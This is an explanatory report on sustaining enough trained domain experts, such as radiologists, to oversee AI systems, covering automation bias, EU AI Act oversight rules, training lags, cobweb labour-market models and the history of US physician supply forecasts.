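# Keeping enough trained human experts to oversee AI when training takes longer than forecasts can see

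## What do human experts do in overseeing AI, and how long does it take to train one?

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system does, with the knowledge and authority to correct or stop it. In medicine, law, engineering and science, this work usually falls to domain experts, who are people trained to practise in those fields rather than experts in AI. They take years to train, more than ten in some medical specialties, and forecasts of what AI will do over such a period differ widely. Governments, hospitals and universities therefore have to decide how many people to train before they can know how many they will need.

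Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, already check reports drafted by AI. From November 2023 to April 2024, an AI model at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, drafted a report on each X-ray within seconds. Radiologists at some sites could open the draft, compare it with the image, edit it and sign it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 of these reports with an equal number that the same radiologists had written earlier. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Fellow radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy.

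The same team tested whether the drafts could identify an unexpected pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall and can kill quickly. Among 97,651 X-rays, the radiologists' final reports recorded 33 cases that met the test's criteria and led to a call to the patient's doctors. The AI system flagged 24 of them. Its drafts recorded no significant pneumothorax in the other nine, eight of which the radiologist had described as small, suspected or uncertain. The AI may have missed more, because Huang and colleagues used the radiologists' reports as the standard, so the count excludes any case that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked.

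To catch one of those nine, a radiologist has to see a faint line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall, and tell it from a fold of skin that looks much the same. The radiologist must also use the patient's history and earlier images to judge how likely the finding is, and know when a small pneumothorax justifies a telephone call. The draft contains none of this, and its faults are not always obvious. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5 percent of AI reports and 73.3 percent of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5 percent of the AI reports and 17.8 percent of the radiologists' reports had missed something.

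A knowledgeable radiologist may still defer to the AI, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment covered by the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experimenters had invented the AI product and planted the errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. Experience gave partial protection, but it also takes the longest to develop.

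Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, define verification capacity as the ability of the available people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. Because this capacity is specific to a kind of error, employing forty radiologists does not show that a hospital can find small pneumothoraxes when the software is down.

### Who does the overseeing

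The Northwestern radiologists are practitioners who check AI output in the course of their own work. A lawyer who looks up every case cited in an AI-drafted brief and a structural engineer who recalculates a load before approving a drawing do the same job. Practitioners can change what happens in each case, but they are badly placed to see patterns because they see one case at a time. In the Northwestern test, urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes appeared in about one in 3,000 X-rays. The radiologists who used the drafts on chest X-rays read a median of 202 each, so most of them would never have seen a case that the AI missed.

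AI companies employ domain experts to grade a model's work across many cases, often before its release. For GDPval, a test by the AI company OpenAI, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 work tasks and then graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that these professionals had fourteen years' experience on average and that the graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent. Graders can show that a model fails at a certain kind of task, but they have no say in how a hospital uses its output in a particular case.

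Auditors and regulators examine systems from outside. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk products before sale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduces a list of codes for types of AI system, meant to ensure that a notified body is competent in the types it assesses. Its preamble calls for the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". Someone who examines a radiology product needs to know something about radiology as well as software, and most people who know radiology trained as practitioners.

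All three groups therefore draw on the same supply of experts. A radiologist who spends Fridays grading model outputs has less time to read scans, and a workforce plan based only on patient numbers will leave out the time spent grading.

### How long the training takes

*The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), puts a US doctor's training after college at seven to 15 years. Medical school normally takes four of them. Students spend most of the first two in classrooms and laboratories and the last two with patients, supervised by experienced physicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*. Qualified doctors then train in a specialty during residency, which is years of supervised, paid practice. They may follow it with a fellowship, which is further training in a narrower field.

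The American Board of Radiology's *Get Certified in Diagnostic Radiology (DR)* requires a preliminary year of general clinical training, then a four-year residency, with a three-day examination after the first 36 months. A fellowship is optional, but 93.4 percent of radiology residents went on to one in a 2009 survey cited by *Diagnostic Radiology Fellowship Applicant Selection Criteria*. A resident writing in The New Republic (2024) put the fellowship's length at one to two years. Family medicine and anesthesiology take less time. Most family medicine residencies last three years, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. Anesthesiology takes four, and *Comparing characteristics and perspectives of U.S. anesthesiology fellows in training* reports that almost 60 percent of recent graduates added a fellowship, typically of one year.

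| US specialty | Mostly classroom | Supervised practice before any fellowship | Usual fellowship | Total after college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 2 years | 5 years | Optional | 7 years |
| Anesthesiology | 2 years | 6 years | 1 year, for more than half | 8–9 years |
| Diagnostic radiology | 2 years | 7 years | 1–2 years, for nearly all | 10–11 years with fellowship |

Most professions outside medicine grant a licence sooner. An American lawyer usually needs three years of law school after a bachelor's degree. A licensed professional engineer typically needs a four-year degree and about four years of work under other engineers. These figures understate how long it takes to train someone to check another's work, because a new lawyer learns much of the craft as a junior in a firm, after getting a licence.

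A university can add seats to a lecture hall fairly cheaply, but a radiologist spends only two of ten or eleven years of training there. The remaining years require patients, scans and senior doctors with time to supervise, so the number of current experts limits how many new ones a country can train. Trainees spend those years largely on ordinary cases. The resident in The New Republic objected to the idea that AI should take over the "easy" scans, because they become easy only after a trainee has read thousands of them.

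### Stock, inflow, attrition and lag

Workforce planners keep a simple account. The stock is the number of experts there are now, the inflow is those who qualify each year, and attrition is those who leave through retirement, death or a change of career. The account runs:

next year's stock = this year's stock − attrition + inflow

Suppose a country has 1,000 experts in some field. Each year 4 percent of them leave and 40 new ones qualify, so the total stays at 1,000. Suppose also that the training lag, the time from when a person starts training to when they can do the work, is ten years. In year 1 the government expects AI to take over much of the field, so it cuts the number of training places from 40 to 20.

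The stock stays the same for ten years because the people who qualify in those years had already started training. The first small class qualifies in year 11, and the stock falls to 980. Suppose the government notices at once and restores all 40 places in year 12. The restored class will not qualify until year 22. Ten more small classes qualify before then, and the stock falls to about 819 by the end of year 21. The gap then closes by only 4 percent a year, so recovering half of the loss takes another 17 years.

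The example is simpler than real professions, where trainees drop out and attrition varies with pay and working conditions. Attrition is also one of the few things that can change quickly, since a hospital can persuade a 64-year-old radiologist to delay retirement but cannot shorten a medical student's training. Recruiting from abroad helps less than it might, because candidates on the ABR's alternate pathway for international medical graduates can take the final certifying examination only after a fourth year of training.

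Gan and Gan apply the same accounting method to skill. In their account, future verification capacity is what remains of present capacity plus what is gained from practice and training that have newly taken effect. An expert who stays in the job but can no longer find errors unaided therefore stops counting toward that capacity.

The number of experts who qualify now depends on decisions made years ago. In 2026, 1,598 residents took the ABR's qualifying examination for the first time, and 93 percent passed. In 2016, there were 1,281 first-time takers. A resident who took the exam in 2026 after training without a break would have entered medical school in about 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

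### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as Gan and Gan summarise it, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

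Neither article applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's 2026 regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore go on using an unchanged AI product for years without either article applying. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices and some other products where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

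The same regulation softened Article 4, which has covered staff knowledge of AI since February 2025. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Gan and Gan point out that, even with the new dates, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI performs the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for a period when the automated part is unavailable. American nuclear regulation is far more exact. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Complying with Article 26 also requires a supply of competent people to hire. In a field with a ten-year training lag, that supply depends on decisions made well before the article takes effect.

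### The planning problem

A student who entered an American medical school in the autumn of 2026 will graduate in 2030, finish the preliminary year in 2031 and complete a radiology residency in 2035. With a fellowship, that student starts work as a specialist in 2036 or 2037 and may then practise for thirty years. Margondai and colleagues found that AI systems had repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or passing it in one to two years on bounded tasks with clear answers. At that pace, at least five such changes could happen during the student's training.

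A residency place for this student must have funding by 2031, at least four years before anyone can see what work a new radiologist will have. Teaching hospitals spend $26.49 billion a year on the direct costs of residency training, according to the AAMC, which represents those hospitals and wants Congress to fund more places. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, covers 24 percent of that through payments that the government has effectively frozen since 1997.

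## Why do long training times produce shortages and gluts?

In many professions, the number of people trained depends mostly on what students choose to study, although governments and teaching hospitals largely decide how many doctors to train. A student who picks engineering in 2026 will look for a job in about 2030, and so has to predict the job market four years ahead. Economists use this delay to explain why employers in skilled professions complain of shortages in some years and graduates struggle to find work in others.

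Economists call this explanation the cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates it with the founding of NASA in 1958. A large new employer wants engineers at once, but training one takes about four years, so employers bid up the pay of existing engineers. Higher pay attracts more students. When they graduate four years later, employers will hire that many only at lower pay, and talk of a shortage turns into talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, and after another four years engineers are scarce again.

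### The model in numbers

The simplest version has two equations:

pay now = a − b × entrants now

entrants now = c + d × pay one training period ago

Entrants are people who finish training and start work. The strength of demand is *a*, and *b* is how much each extra entrant lowers pay. The general level of entry is set by *c*, and *d* is how many extra students each extra unit of pay attracts. For simplicity, each period's entrants are treated as the whole workforce.

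Suppose that pay, in thousands of dollars, is 200 minus the number of entrants, and that the number of entrants is 20 plus 0.8 times the previous period's pay. Both settle at 100. Demand then rises, and employers will pay 18 more for any given number of entrants. Nobody new can qualify yet, so pay jumps to 118. That attracts about 114 entrants, who arrive one training period later and push pay down to 103.6. The lower pay attracts only about 103, and pay climbs back to 115.1. Pay keeps moving above and below a new settled level of 110, and each swing is 0.8 times the size of the one before.

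The swings shrink whenever b × d is less than 1, which means that a rise in pay attracts fewer extra students than the number of jobs it leads employers to cut. In the example, b is 1 and d is 0.8, so the swings shrink. If d is 1.2 instead, and c is −20 so that the market still starts at 100, each swing is larger than the last.

| Training periods since demand rose | Entrants, response of 0.8 | Pay, response of 0.8 | Entrants, response of 1.2 | Pay, response of 1.2 |
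|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 118.0 | 100 | 118.0 |
| 1 | 114 | 103.6 | 122 | 96.4 |
| 2 | 103 | 115.1 | 96 | 122.3 |
| 3 | 112 | 105.9 | 127 | 91.2 |
| 4 | 105 | 113.3 | 89 | 128.5 |
| 10 | 107 | 110.9 | 49 | 169.0 |

Even with the weaker response, pay takes ten training periods to come within one point of its settled level. That is 40 years for a four-year course and 100 years for a ten-year one. Students make the same mistake in both cases, and the swings are equally large, but each shortage or glut lasts two and a half times as long with the ten-year course. Demand would change many times in a century, so a profession with ten-year training that behaved this way would never settle.

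### Freeman's engineers and lawyers

The economist Richard Freeman applied the model to American engineers in a 1971 book and updated it in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), which covers 1948 to 1972. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) sets out the equations. In these equations, first-year enrolment rises with engineers' starting salaries and with the previous year's enrolment, and falls when other professions pay more. Starting salaries fall when more engineers graduate, and rise with spending on research and development and with the output of durable goods.

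Substituting the second equation into the first implies that a large graduating class should reduce enrolment the following year, a prediction that does not need salary data. The 1971 version, which used data up to 1967, accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in enrolment and starting salaries, and the size of the graduating class had the predicted effect.

Syverson extended the series to 1986. First-year engineering enrolment fell to about 30,000 soon after 1948, climbed to about 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped, and returned to 80,000 in the mid-1960s. It dropped sharply in the early 1970s, then grew faster than ever until 1982, when it began to fall again. Population does not explain these swings, because the number of 18-year-old men was growing during the slump of the early 1970s and shrinking when enrolment peaked.

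Relative pay and research spending tracked enrolment much more closely. This supports Freeman's view that students respond to the job market, but it weakens the case for a self-sustaining cycle. The federal government paid for about half of American research and development and cut that spending from the mid-1960s, so engineering would have slumped even if no earlier class had been too large. Syverson also points out that steadily growing demand can absorb every large class, preventing a glut.

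The size of the swings depends on how strongly students respond to changes in pay. *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply of Educated Labor* (Freeman, 1982) reviews estimates for several professions. When a profession's pay rose by 1 percent, the number of people entering it typically rose by less than 1 percent in the first year, and by about 2 to 4 percent if the higher pay lasted. This delayed response is large enough to cause shortages and gluts. Even so, Freeman judged the engineering cycle to be "stable and dampened", meaning that only a large shock would make supply overshoot badly.

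In Freeman's 1975 study of American lawyers, law school enrolment relative to the number of new bachelor of arts graduates took about four to five years to go from peak to trough, which fits a three-year course followed by a search for work. Little (1989), in *The Market for Lawyers in British Columbia*, fitted Freeman's model to the province for 1951 to 1983 and found that the market adjusted with a lag of about four years. Little concluded that the market corrected itself and that limiting the number of law students would mainly protect lawyers' incomes.

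Complaints of a glut can be misleading. The number of lawyers per 100,000 people in British Columbia rose from 71 in the early 1950s to 163 in 1982–83, and many lawyers thought the province had too many. Yet their average income rose from 1.14 to 1.40 times that of other professionals over the same period. Employers' complaints of a shortage also need careful interpretation. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in 1959 that vacancies are normal while demand is rising, because firms take time to raise pay and students take time to qualify.

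### Do students look ahead?

The cobweb model works only if students keep making the same mistake. Pashigian (1976), in *The Market for Lawyers*, objected to Freeman's account of law on these grounds. If students regularly misjudged the market, some should notice the pattern, enrol during a glut, graduate into a shortage and earn more than those who enrolled during a shortage. Pashigian added that law graduates can move into other kinds of business when lawyers' pay is low, which limits how far a glut can depress it.

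Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) used data on American engineers to test the cobweb assumption that students judge the future by current pay alone. In their model, students weigh the pay they expect over a career, giving less weight to distant earnings. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) describes an earlier version of the work, which compared students who considered only current pay with others who used past pay, estimates of future pay, or a mixture of the two. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students do look ahead, and the 2004 paper reports that a model with partly forward-looking students fits the data reasonably well. Enrolment was still very sensitive to career prospects, but it should swing less than the simple cobweb predicts.

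Some of Freeman's evidence fits either view. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, full engineering schools discourage new students, because the people already enrolled will be competing for jobs when the newcomers graduate. A student who looks only at this year's crowded job market will also stay away. Low enrolment after a large class therefore cannot show whether students are looking ahead or only at the current market. Ryoo and Rosen's direct comparison of expectations is better evidence on that point, though it concerns a four-year degree leading to a well-known job market.

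If students forecast rationally, the repeated overshooting mostly disappears, but the training delay remains. Even a student with perfect foresight cannot become an engineer in less than four years, so a sudden rise in demand still produces a shortage. Some later swings can also remain. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, studied Canadian scientists and engineers and modelled a one-time improvement in research funding. Even with rational forecasts, the number of science graduates first rose, then stayed below normal for a long period because the extra graduates were still in the market.

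Longer training also makes sensible students more cautious. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, a set of teaching simulations based on Ryoo and Rosen's equations, compares courses of four, seven and ten years after the same rise in demand. The simulated rise fades by a fifth each year, so about 41 percent of it is left after four years, 21 percent after seven and 11 percent after ten. The longer the course, the fewer extra students enrol, because less of the benefit will be left when they qualify. In the simple cobweb model, the length of the course doesn't affect how many people enrol.

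When training takes ten years, the more likely danger may be that too few people respond to a shortage, provided that students expect it to fade. Many more would start training if everyone believed the shortage was permanent, and that could produce a glut if they were wrong.

The National Research Council's workshop doubted that the engineering model would work as well for people with doctorates. Their training is longer, and forecasting earnings seven years into a career is much harder than forecasting a starting salary. Students most need to know when demand will turn, but turning points become visible in the data only years later. Research grants also create jobs for doctoral students, whether or not anyone will want to employ them afterwards.

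Ryoo and Rosen argued that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about future conditions than students and employers do. This applies to funding the training of future overseers, because governments have no obvious advantage in predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job. The argument is weaker where society needs a skill that employers have little reason to pay for, because expected pay then understates what another trained person is worth to society.

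### Petroleum engineering and computer science

Petroleum engineering is a small field that depends on the price of oil, which is very volatile. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Kuehn and Salzman (2018) compared American engineers' pay between 2005 and 2014 and found that it rose little in most branches, while in petroleum engineering it was already high and rose sharply, with the median passing $100,000. Many students enrolled in the subject. The price of oil then roughly halved in the second half of 2014, and those who had enrolled near the top of the boom graduated into a slump. Enrolment fell steeply in the years that followed.

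The students behaved much as the cobweb model predicts, but their pay fell mainly because the oil price fell, whereas in the pure model a large class drives down its own wages. A smaller class would also have had trouble finding work. The training lag turned an ordinary change in demand into a mismatch that lasted for years, because students could not foresee the fall in the oil price and universities had already admitted them when it came. Experts whose work AI may take over face the same kind of risk, since the change in demand would also come from outside their profession.

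Computer science is at an earlier stage. American enrolment in computing fell in the autumn of 2025 after years of growth. The drop was steepest among graduate students, many of whom come from abroad, so visa restrictions probably account for part of it. Some students may avoid the subject because recent graduates cannot find junior jobs, which is a reaction to today's market, as in the cobweb. Others may be looking ahead to 2029, when AI could be writing most software. Enrolment counts do not show how many students have each reason.

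If demand for programmers recovers, the small class that started in 2025 will graduate into a shortage in 2029, pay will rise, and students will return. If AI has permanently reduced demand, there will be no shortage when that class graduates. Three more classes will have enrolled before anyone knows which is true, or nine in a field where training takes ten years.

*Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that students look at a profession's average pay over many years instead of its current pay. This helps them avoid being misled by a temporary boom, but it won't help if AI makes the past a bad guide to the next thirty years.

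### Existing experts and limited places

The simple model leaves out everyone who is already at work, so it overstates the size of the swings. In the profession of 1,000 people described earlier, 40 leave and 40 qualify each year. A class a quarter larger than usual adds ten extra people, only 1 percent of the workforce, so pay hardly moves. Freeman's review also notes that young people change their plans readily but few older specialists retrain, so total supply responds much less than enrolment does.

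The existing stock gives less protection when training is long. With a ten-year lag, ten classes can enrol before the first reaches the job market and affects pay. If each class is a quarter larger than usual, the profession has about 84 extra people, or 8 percent more than before, by the time the tenth has qualified. The stock makes the swings smaller and smoother, but a surplus like this disappears as slowly as the shortfall did in the earlier example.

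Engineering can also adjust without new students. According to Kuehn and Salzman, no more than about half of Americans with engineering degrees worked as engineers between 1993 and 2013, and between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in something else. Some of the people outside the profession could presumably return. Immigration can also change the number of engineers within about a year, according to the National Academy of Engineering, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller. In biology, more than 80 percent of new doctorate holders took temporary research posts at the time of the National Research Council's workshop, so universities and companies had a pool of trained people to hire from. A hospital short of radiologists has few such options, because a physicist or a general practitioner cannot simply start reading scans.

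The National Research Council warned that employers who cannot find substitutes quickly may accept less qualified people. The shortage then shows up as more errors and more need for supervision, not as unfilled vacancies.

Limits on training places change the pattern again. In the worked example, suppose the schools can produce only 104 people in each period, but the new settled level requires 108. Pay jumps to 118 when demand rises, falls to 114 when the first full class qualifies, and stays there. The cap prevents a glut, but the shortage lasts until somebody adds places. In medicine, a limit on the total number of places still allows graduates to crowd into one specialty and avoid another.

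Adding training places also takes time. Pashigian found that American law schools had been slow to expand even when many more people wanted to become lawyers. The American Bar Association, which approves law schools, had kept out schools run for profit and set minimum standards for the rest. Existing schools had little reason to grow, since a university's central administration might take the extra income. In Pashigian's model, new places therefore fill only part of the gap in any year. Pashigian estimated that the number of lawyers approached its long-run level very slowly, and found no sign of the cobweb's rapid reversals.

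This second delay adds to the training lag. If a government takes five years to approve, fund and staff a new medical school, and students take ten more to become specialists, the first specialists will start work 15 years after the decision. Even if demand has fallen by then, the school will probably keep admitting students because it has buildings and permanent staff. In such a field, students' forecasts affect supply less than those of the officials who set the number of places.

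## How wrong have official forecasts of physician numbers been, and why?

Officials who set the number of training places usually start from a forecast. Advisers to the US government forecast a shortage of physicians in 1959, large surpluses in 1980 and 1994, and another shortage in 2005. They were fairly good at predicting how many physicians the country would have but much worse at predicting how many it would need, mainly because they misjudged how much medical care people would use.

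### From shortage to surplus

In 1959, a group advising the Surgeon General forecast that the United States would be 40,000 physicians short by 1975. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration's *The Physician Workforce* (2008), this warning helped persuade the federal government to subsidise larger medical schools and admit more foreign-trained physicians. The number of active physicians doubled, from 308,487 in 1970 to 627,723 in 1992. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) calculates that the number per 100,000 people rose from 151 to 245.

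Opinion shifted long before the growth stopped. In 1976 Congress declared that the country had enough physicians, though too few in some specialties and places. That year the government set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to study the problem. Jacoby (1981), who had directed the federal office that staffed the committee, set out its results in *Physician Manpower*.

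GMENAC expected 535,750 physicians in 1990 and a requirement for 466,000, a surplus of 69,750. For 2000 it expected 642,950 physicians and a requirement for 498,250, a surplus of 144,700. The surplus for 2000 was 29 percent of the requirement, the figure given in the introduction to a later essay by Tarlov, the committee's chairman. The 22 percent given in other accounts is the same surplus as a share of the supply. The same model showed a shortage in 1978, two years after Congress had declared the supply sufficient.

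The committee wanted no new medical schools and far fewer foreign-trained physicians. It also wanted entering classes in 1984 to be at least 10 percent smaller than in 1978, which meant 17 percent smaller than in 1980–81. The American College of Physicians (1980) replied that ten-year predictions were too imprecise to justify such a cut.

Medical school enrolment levelled off. *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) puts total enrolment at schools that grant the MD degree at 65,189 in 1980–81 and 66,160 twenty years later. Meanwhile, teaching hospitals filled their residency places with doctors trained abroad. The number of foreign-trained residents and fellows rose from 12,433 in 1988 to 22,706 in 1993, partly because Medicare paid hospitals more when they trained more residents.

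### The forecasts of the 1990s and the cap on residency places

In the early 1990s many experts expected managed care to take over American medicine. Managed care is health insurance that holds down costs by controlling which doctors patients see and which treatments it pays for. Its strictest plans, called health maintenance organisations (HMOs), used fewer specialists than the rest of the country.

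The Council on Graduate Medical Education, which advises Congress and the health department, assumed in *Recommendations to Improve Access to Health Care Through Physician Workforce Reform* (1994) that two-thirds of Americans would belong to tightly managed plans by 2000. On that basis it published a forecast of 35,000 too few generalists and 115,000 too many specialists, a net surplus of 80,000 physicians. Its forecast for 2020 was a net surplus of 120,000. Some later accounts wrongly describe these net figures as surpluses of specialists.

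Other forecasters also predicted a surplus in 2000 but disagreed about its size. California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS* lists estimates from 31,000 physicians (Richard Cooper, a physician and workforce researcher) to 165,000 (Jonathan Weiner, a health policy researcher). Cooper thought the surplus too small to justify cutting training.

In 1996 the Institute of Medicine's committee could not agree on whether the country already had too many physicians, but it advised against opening new medical schools or enlarging existing ones. It also asked the government to limit the residency places that Medicare funded. Congress did so in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, which generally capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital at the number the hospital had trained in 1996. Hospitals could still add residents at their own expense.

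### The return to shortage

Eight years later, the Council on Graduate Medical Education's *Physician Workforce Policy Guidelines for the United States, 2000-2020* (2005) projected a shortage of about 85,000 physicians in 2020, a year for which the Council had previously predicted a surplus of 120,000. The Council recommended enrolling 15 percent more medical students, increasing the number of new residents from 24,000 to 27,000 a year, and gradually raising the Medicare cap.

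The figure of 85,000 came from the middle of wide ranges. The Council thought supply in 2020 could be from 972,000 to 1.08 million, and demand from 1.03 to 1.24 million. Those ranges allow anything from a surplus of about 50,000 to a shortage of about 270,000.

Medical schools responded quickly, and by 2018 first-year enrolment at MD-granting schools was about 30 percent higher than in 2002. But Congress did not add a significant number of places under the Medicare cap until December 2020, almost 16 years after the Council dropped its surplus forecast. It then approved 1,000 places, to be phased in over several years.

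Forecasts since then have continued to show shortages, but their sizes vary widely. In 2024 the AAMC projected a national shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. It assumed that hospitals would keep adding residency places and warned that the shortage would be larger if they did not. Federal projections published the same year put the shortage at about 187,000 in 2037.

| Forecast | Target year | Predicted gap | What happened |
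|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's group, 1959 | 1975 | Shortage of 40,000 | Schools expanded, and Congress declared the total sufficient in 1976 |
| GMENAC, 1980 | 1990 | Surplus of 69,750 | Experts still disagreed in 1996 about whether there was a surplus |
| GMENAC, 1980 | 2000 | Surplus of 144,700 | Supply was 31,000 above forecast, but reports of shortages in some specialties soon followed |
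| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 1994 | 2000 | Surplus of 80,000 | Supply was 24,000 above forecast, with the same reports of shortages |
| Weiner, 1994 | 2000 | Surplus of 165,000 | Strict managed care spread less than expected |
| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 1994 | 2020 | Surplus of 120,000 | The Council replaced this with a forecast of shortage in 2005 |
| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 2005 | 2020 | Shortage of 85,000 | Schools expanded; nobody has an agreed measure of the gap in 2020 |
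| AAMC, 2024 | 2036 | Shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 | Not yet known |
| Federal projections, 2024 | 2037 | Shortage of about 187,000 | Not yet known |

### How forecasters build the numbers

Planners forecast supply using the stock, inflow and attrition described earlier. Most of the physicians who will be working in ten years are already practising or in training, so large errors are unusual. Green and colleagues checked three supply forecasts for 2000, using each forecast's own definition of a physician, and found that all three were within 5 percent of the actual number. GMENAC had forecast 643,000 physicians, and the country had 674,000.

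GMENAC was also a little lucky, because two of its errors partly cancelled out. It assumed that entering classes at MD-granting schools would level off at 18,151, but they turned out somewhat smaller. It also assumed that 4,100 foreign-trained physicians a year would start residency, but 6,077 did so in 1992.

Requirements are harder to forecast. A needs-based forecast starts from illness and asks how many physicians there ought to be. GMENAC's version amounts to this calculation, repeated for hundreds of conditions:

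physicians needed = people with the condition × share who should see a physician or other clinician × visits each per year × share of visits that need a physician ÷ visits one physician can handle per year

Suppose 10 million people have a condition, 60 percent of them should seek care, and each needs three visits a year. If nurses and other staff can handle 20 percent of the visits and a physician can manage 4,000 a year, the country needs 3,600 physicians for this condition. If a second panel of experts prefers four visits and would delegate only 10 percent of them, the country needs 5,400, even though the number of patients and the number of visits a physician can manage are unchanged.

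GMENAC took most of these numbers from panels of experts, who discussed each one until they approached a consensus. The American College of Physicians objected that the panels had to say what should happen in 1990, assuming that nobody faced financial or geographical barriers to care. To show how much the judgements mattered, it noted that one panel concluded the country would need 4,478 specialists in infectious disease, while a second group within GMENAC used the same data to arrive at 1,995.

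Estimates based on actual medical practice were no firmer. GMENAC's standards implied a need for about 30,000 surgical specialists in seven fields. Jacoby compared this with rates of surgery in parts of Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. The country would have needed about 18,000 specialists if it had matched the areas with the lowest rates, and about 38,000 if it had matched those with the highest.

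Because of this imprecision, GMENAC treated any specialty with 80 to 120 percent of its required number of physicians as near balance. It forecast that the total supply of physicians in 1990 would be 115 percent of the number required. That surplus of 70,000 would count as near balance under its rule for single specialties.

A demand-based forecast starts from the care people already receive. The Health Resources and Services Administration has used a model that divides the population into 108 groups by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and insurance. It multiplies the expected size of each group by the group's current use of care, then converts the total into physicians. The projected requirement for physicians rose by 33 percent between 2000 and 2020 assuming no change in habits or staffing, and by 26 percent assuming slightly more managed care and less hospital treatment.

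This method avoids arguments about what care people should have, but it usually assumes that the starting number of physicians is right. If patients are already waiting too long, or having operations they do not need, the forecast carries the problem forward. Jacoby explains that GMENAC rejected the method for this reason. Some forecasters, including Weiner, instead use the staffing of an efficient health plan as their standard.

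A trend forecast extends a long-run pattern. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of physicians had grown with the American economy from 1929 to 2000. They reasoned that richer countries buy more medical care, especially from specialists, and warned in 2002 of a shortage of up to 200,000 physicians by 2020. Critics replied that correlation does not show causation, and that past supply is a poor guide to how many physicians people wanted.

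The choice of method can decide whether a forecast shows a shortage or a surplus. *Physician supply forecast* (Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur, 2009) describes a study of ear, nose and throat specialists in 1994, when the country studied had 7,006 of them. One method put the number required at 6,611, which implied a surplus, while another put it at 8,860, which implied a shortage.

### The assumptions that failed

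The Health Resources and Services Administration gives three reasons why the Council changed its mind between 1994 and 2005. Strict managed care did not spread as expected, partly because patients disliked its limits. More graduates chose primary care. The Council also began to assume that economic growth would increase the use of physicians, as Cooper had argued.

The Council's own figures suggest that managed care mattered less than this account implies. In 1994 the Council assumed that managed care would require 171 physicians per 100,000 members, half of them generalists, and that everyone else would require 174 per 100,000, a third of them generalists. On those assumptions, moving two-thirds of a population of about 275 million into managed care would cut the number of specialists needed by about 56,000, but the total number of physicians needed by only about 5,500.

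Managed care can thus account for about half of the predicted surplus of specialists, but almost none of the net surplus of 80,000. The net surplus came mostly from assuming that the early-1990s ratio of physicians to population would still be enough in 2000. By 2000 the country had about 204 patient-care physicians per 100,000 people, well above 174, and the Council was soon predicting a shortage.

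Weiner relied more heavily on HMO staffing. Other researchers objected that HMO members also saw specialists outside their plans, so the plans' own staffing understated the physician care members used. The Council had raised its HMO ratio by 25 percent to allow for the older and poorer patients who would join, and that adjustment alone accounted for about 63,000 physicians.

Working hours explain part of GMENAC's error. GMENAC assumed the share of physicians who were women would stay the same, but by the mid-2000s about half of new graduates were women, who on average worked fewer hours than men. Physicians under 36 also worked 10 percent fewer hours in 2002 than in 1985, although those aged 46 to 55 appear to have worked more.

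There were 674,000 physicians in 2000, and GMENAC had estimated that 498,250 would be needed, so there should have been a surplus of about 176,000. Even if every physician had cut their hours by a tenth, that would have removed only about 67,000 of it, so most of the missing surplus must have another explanation.

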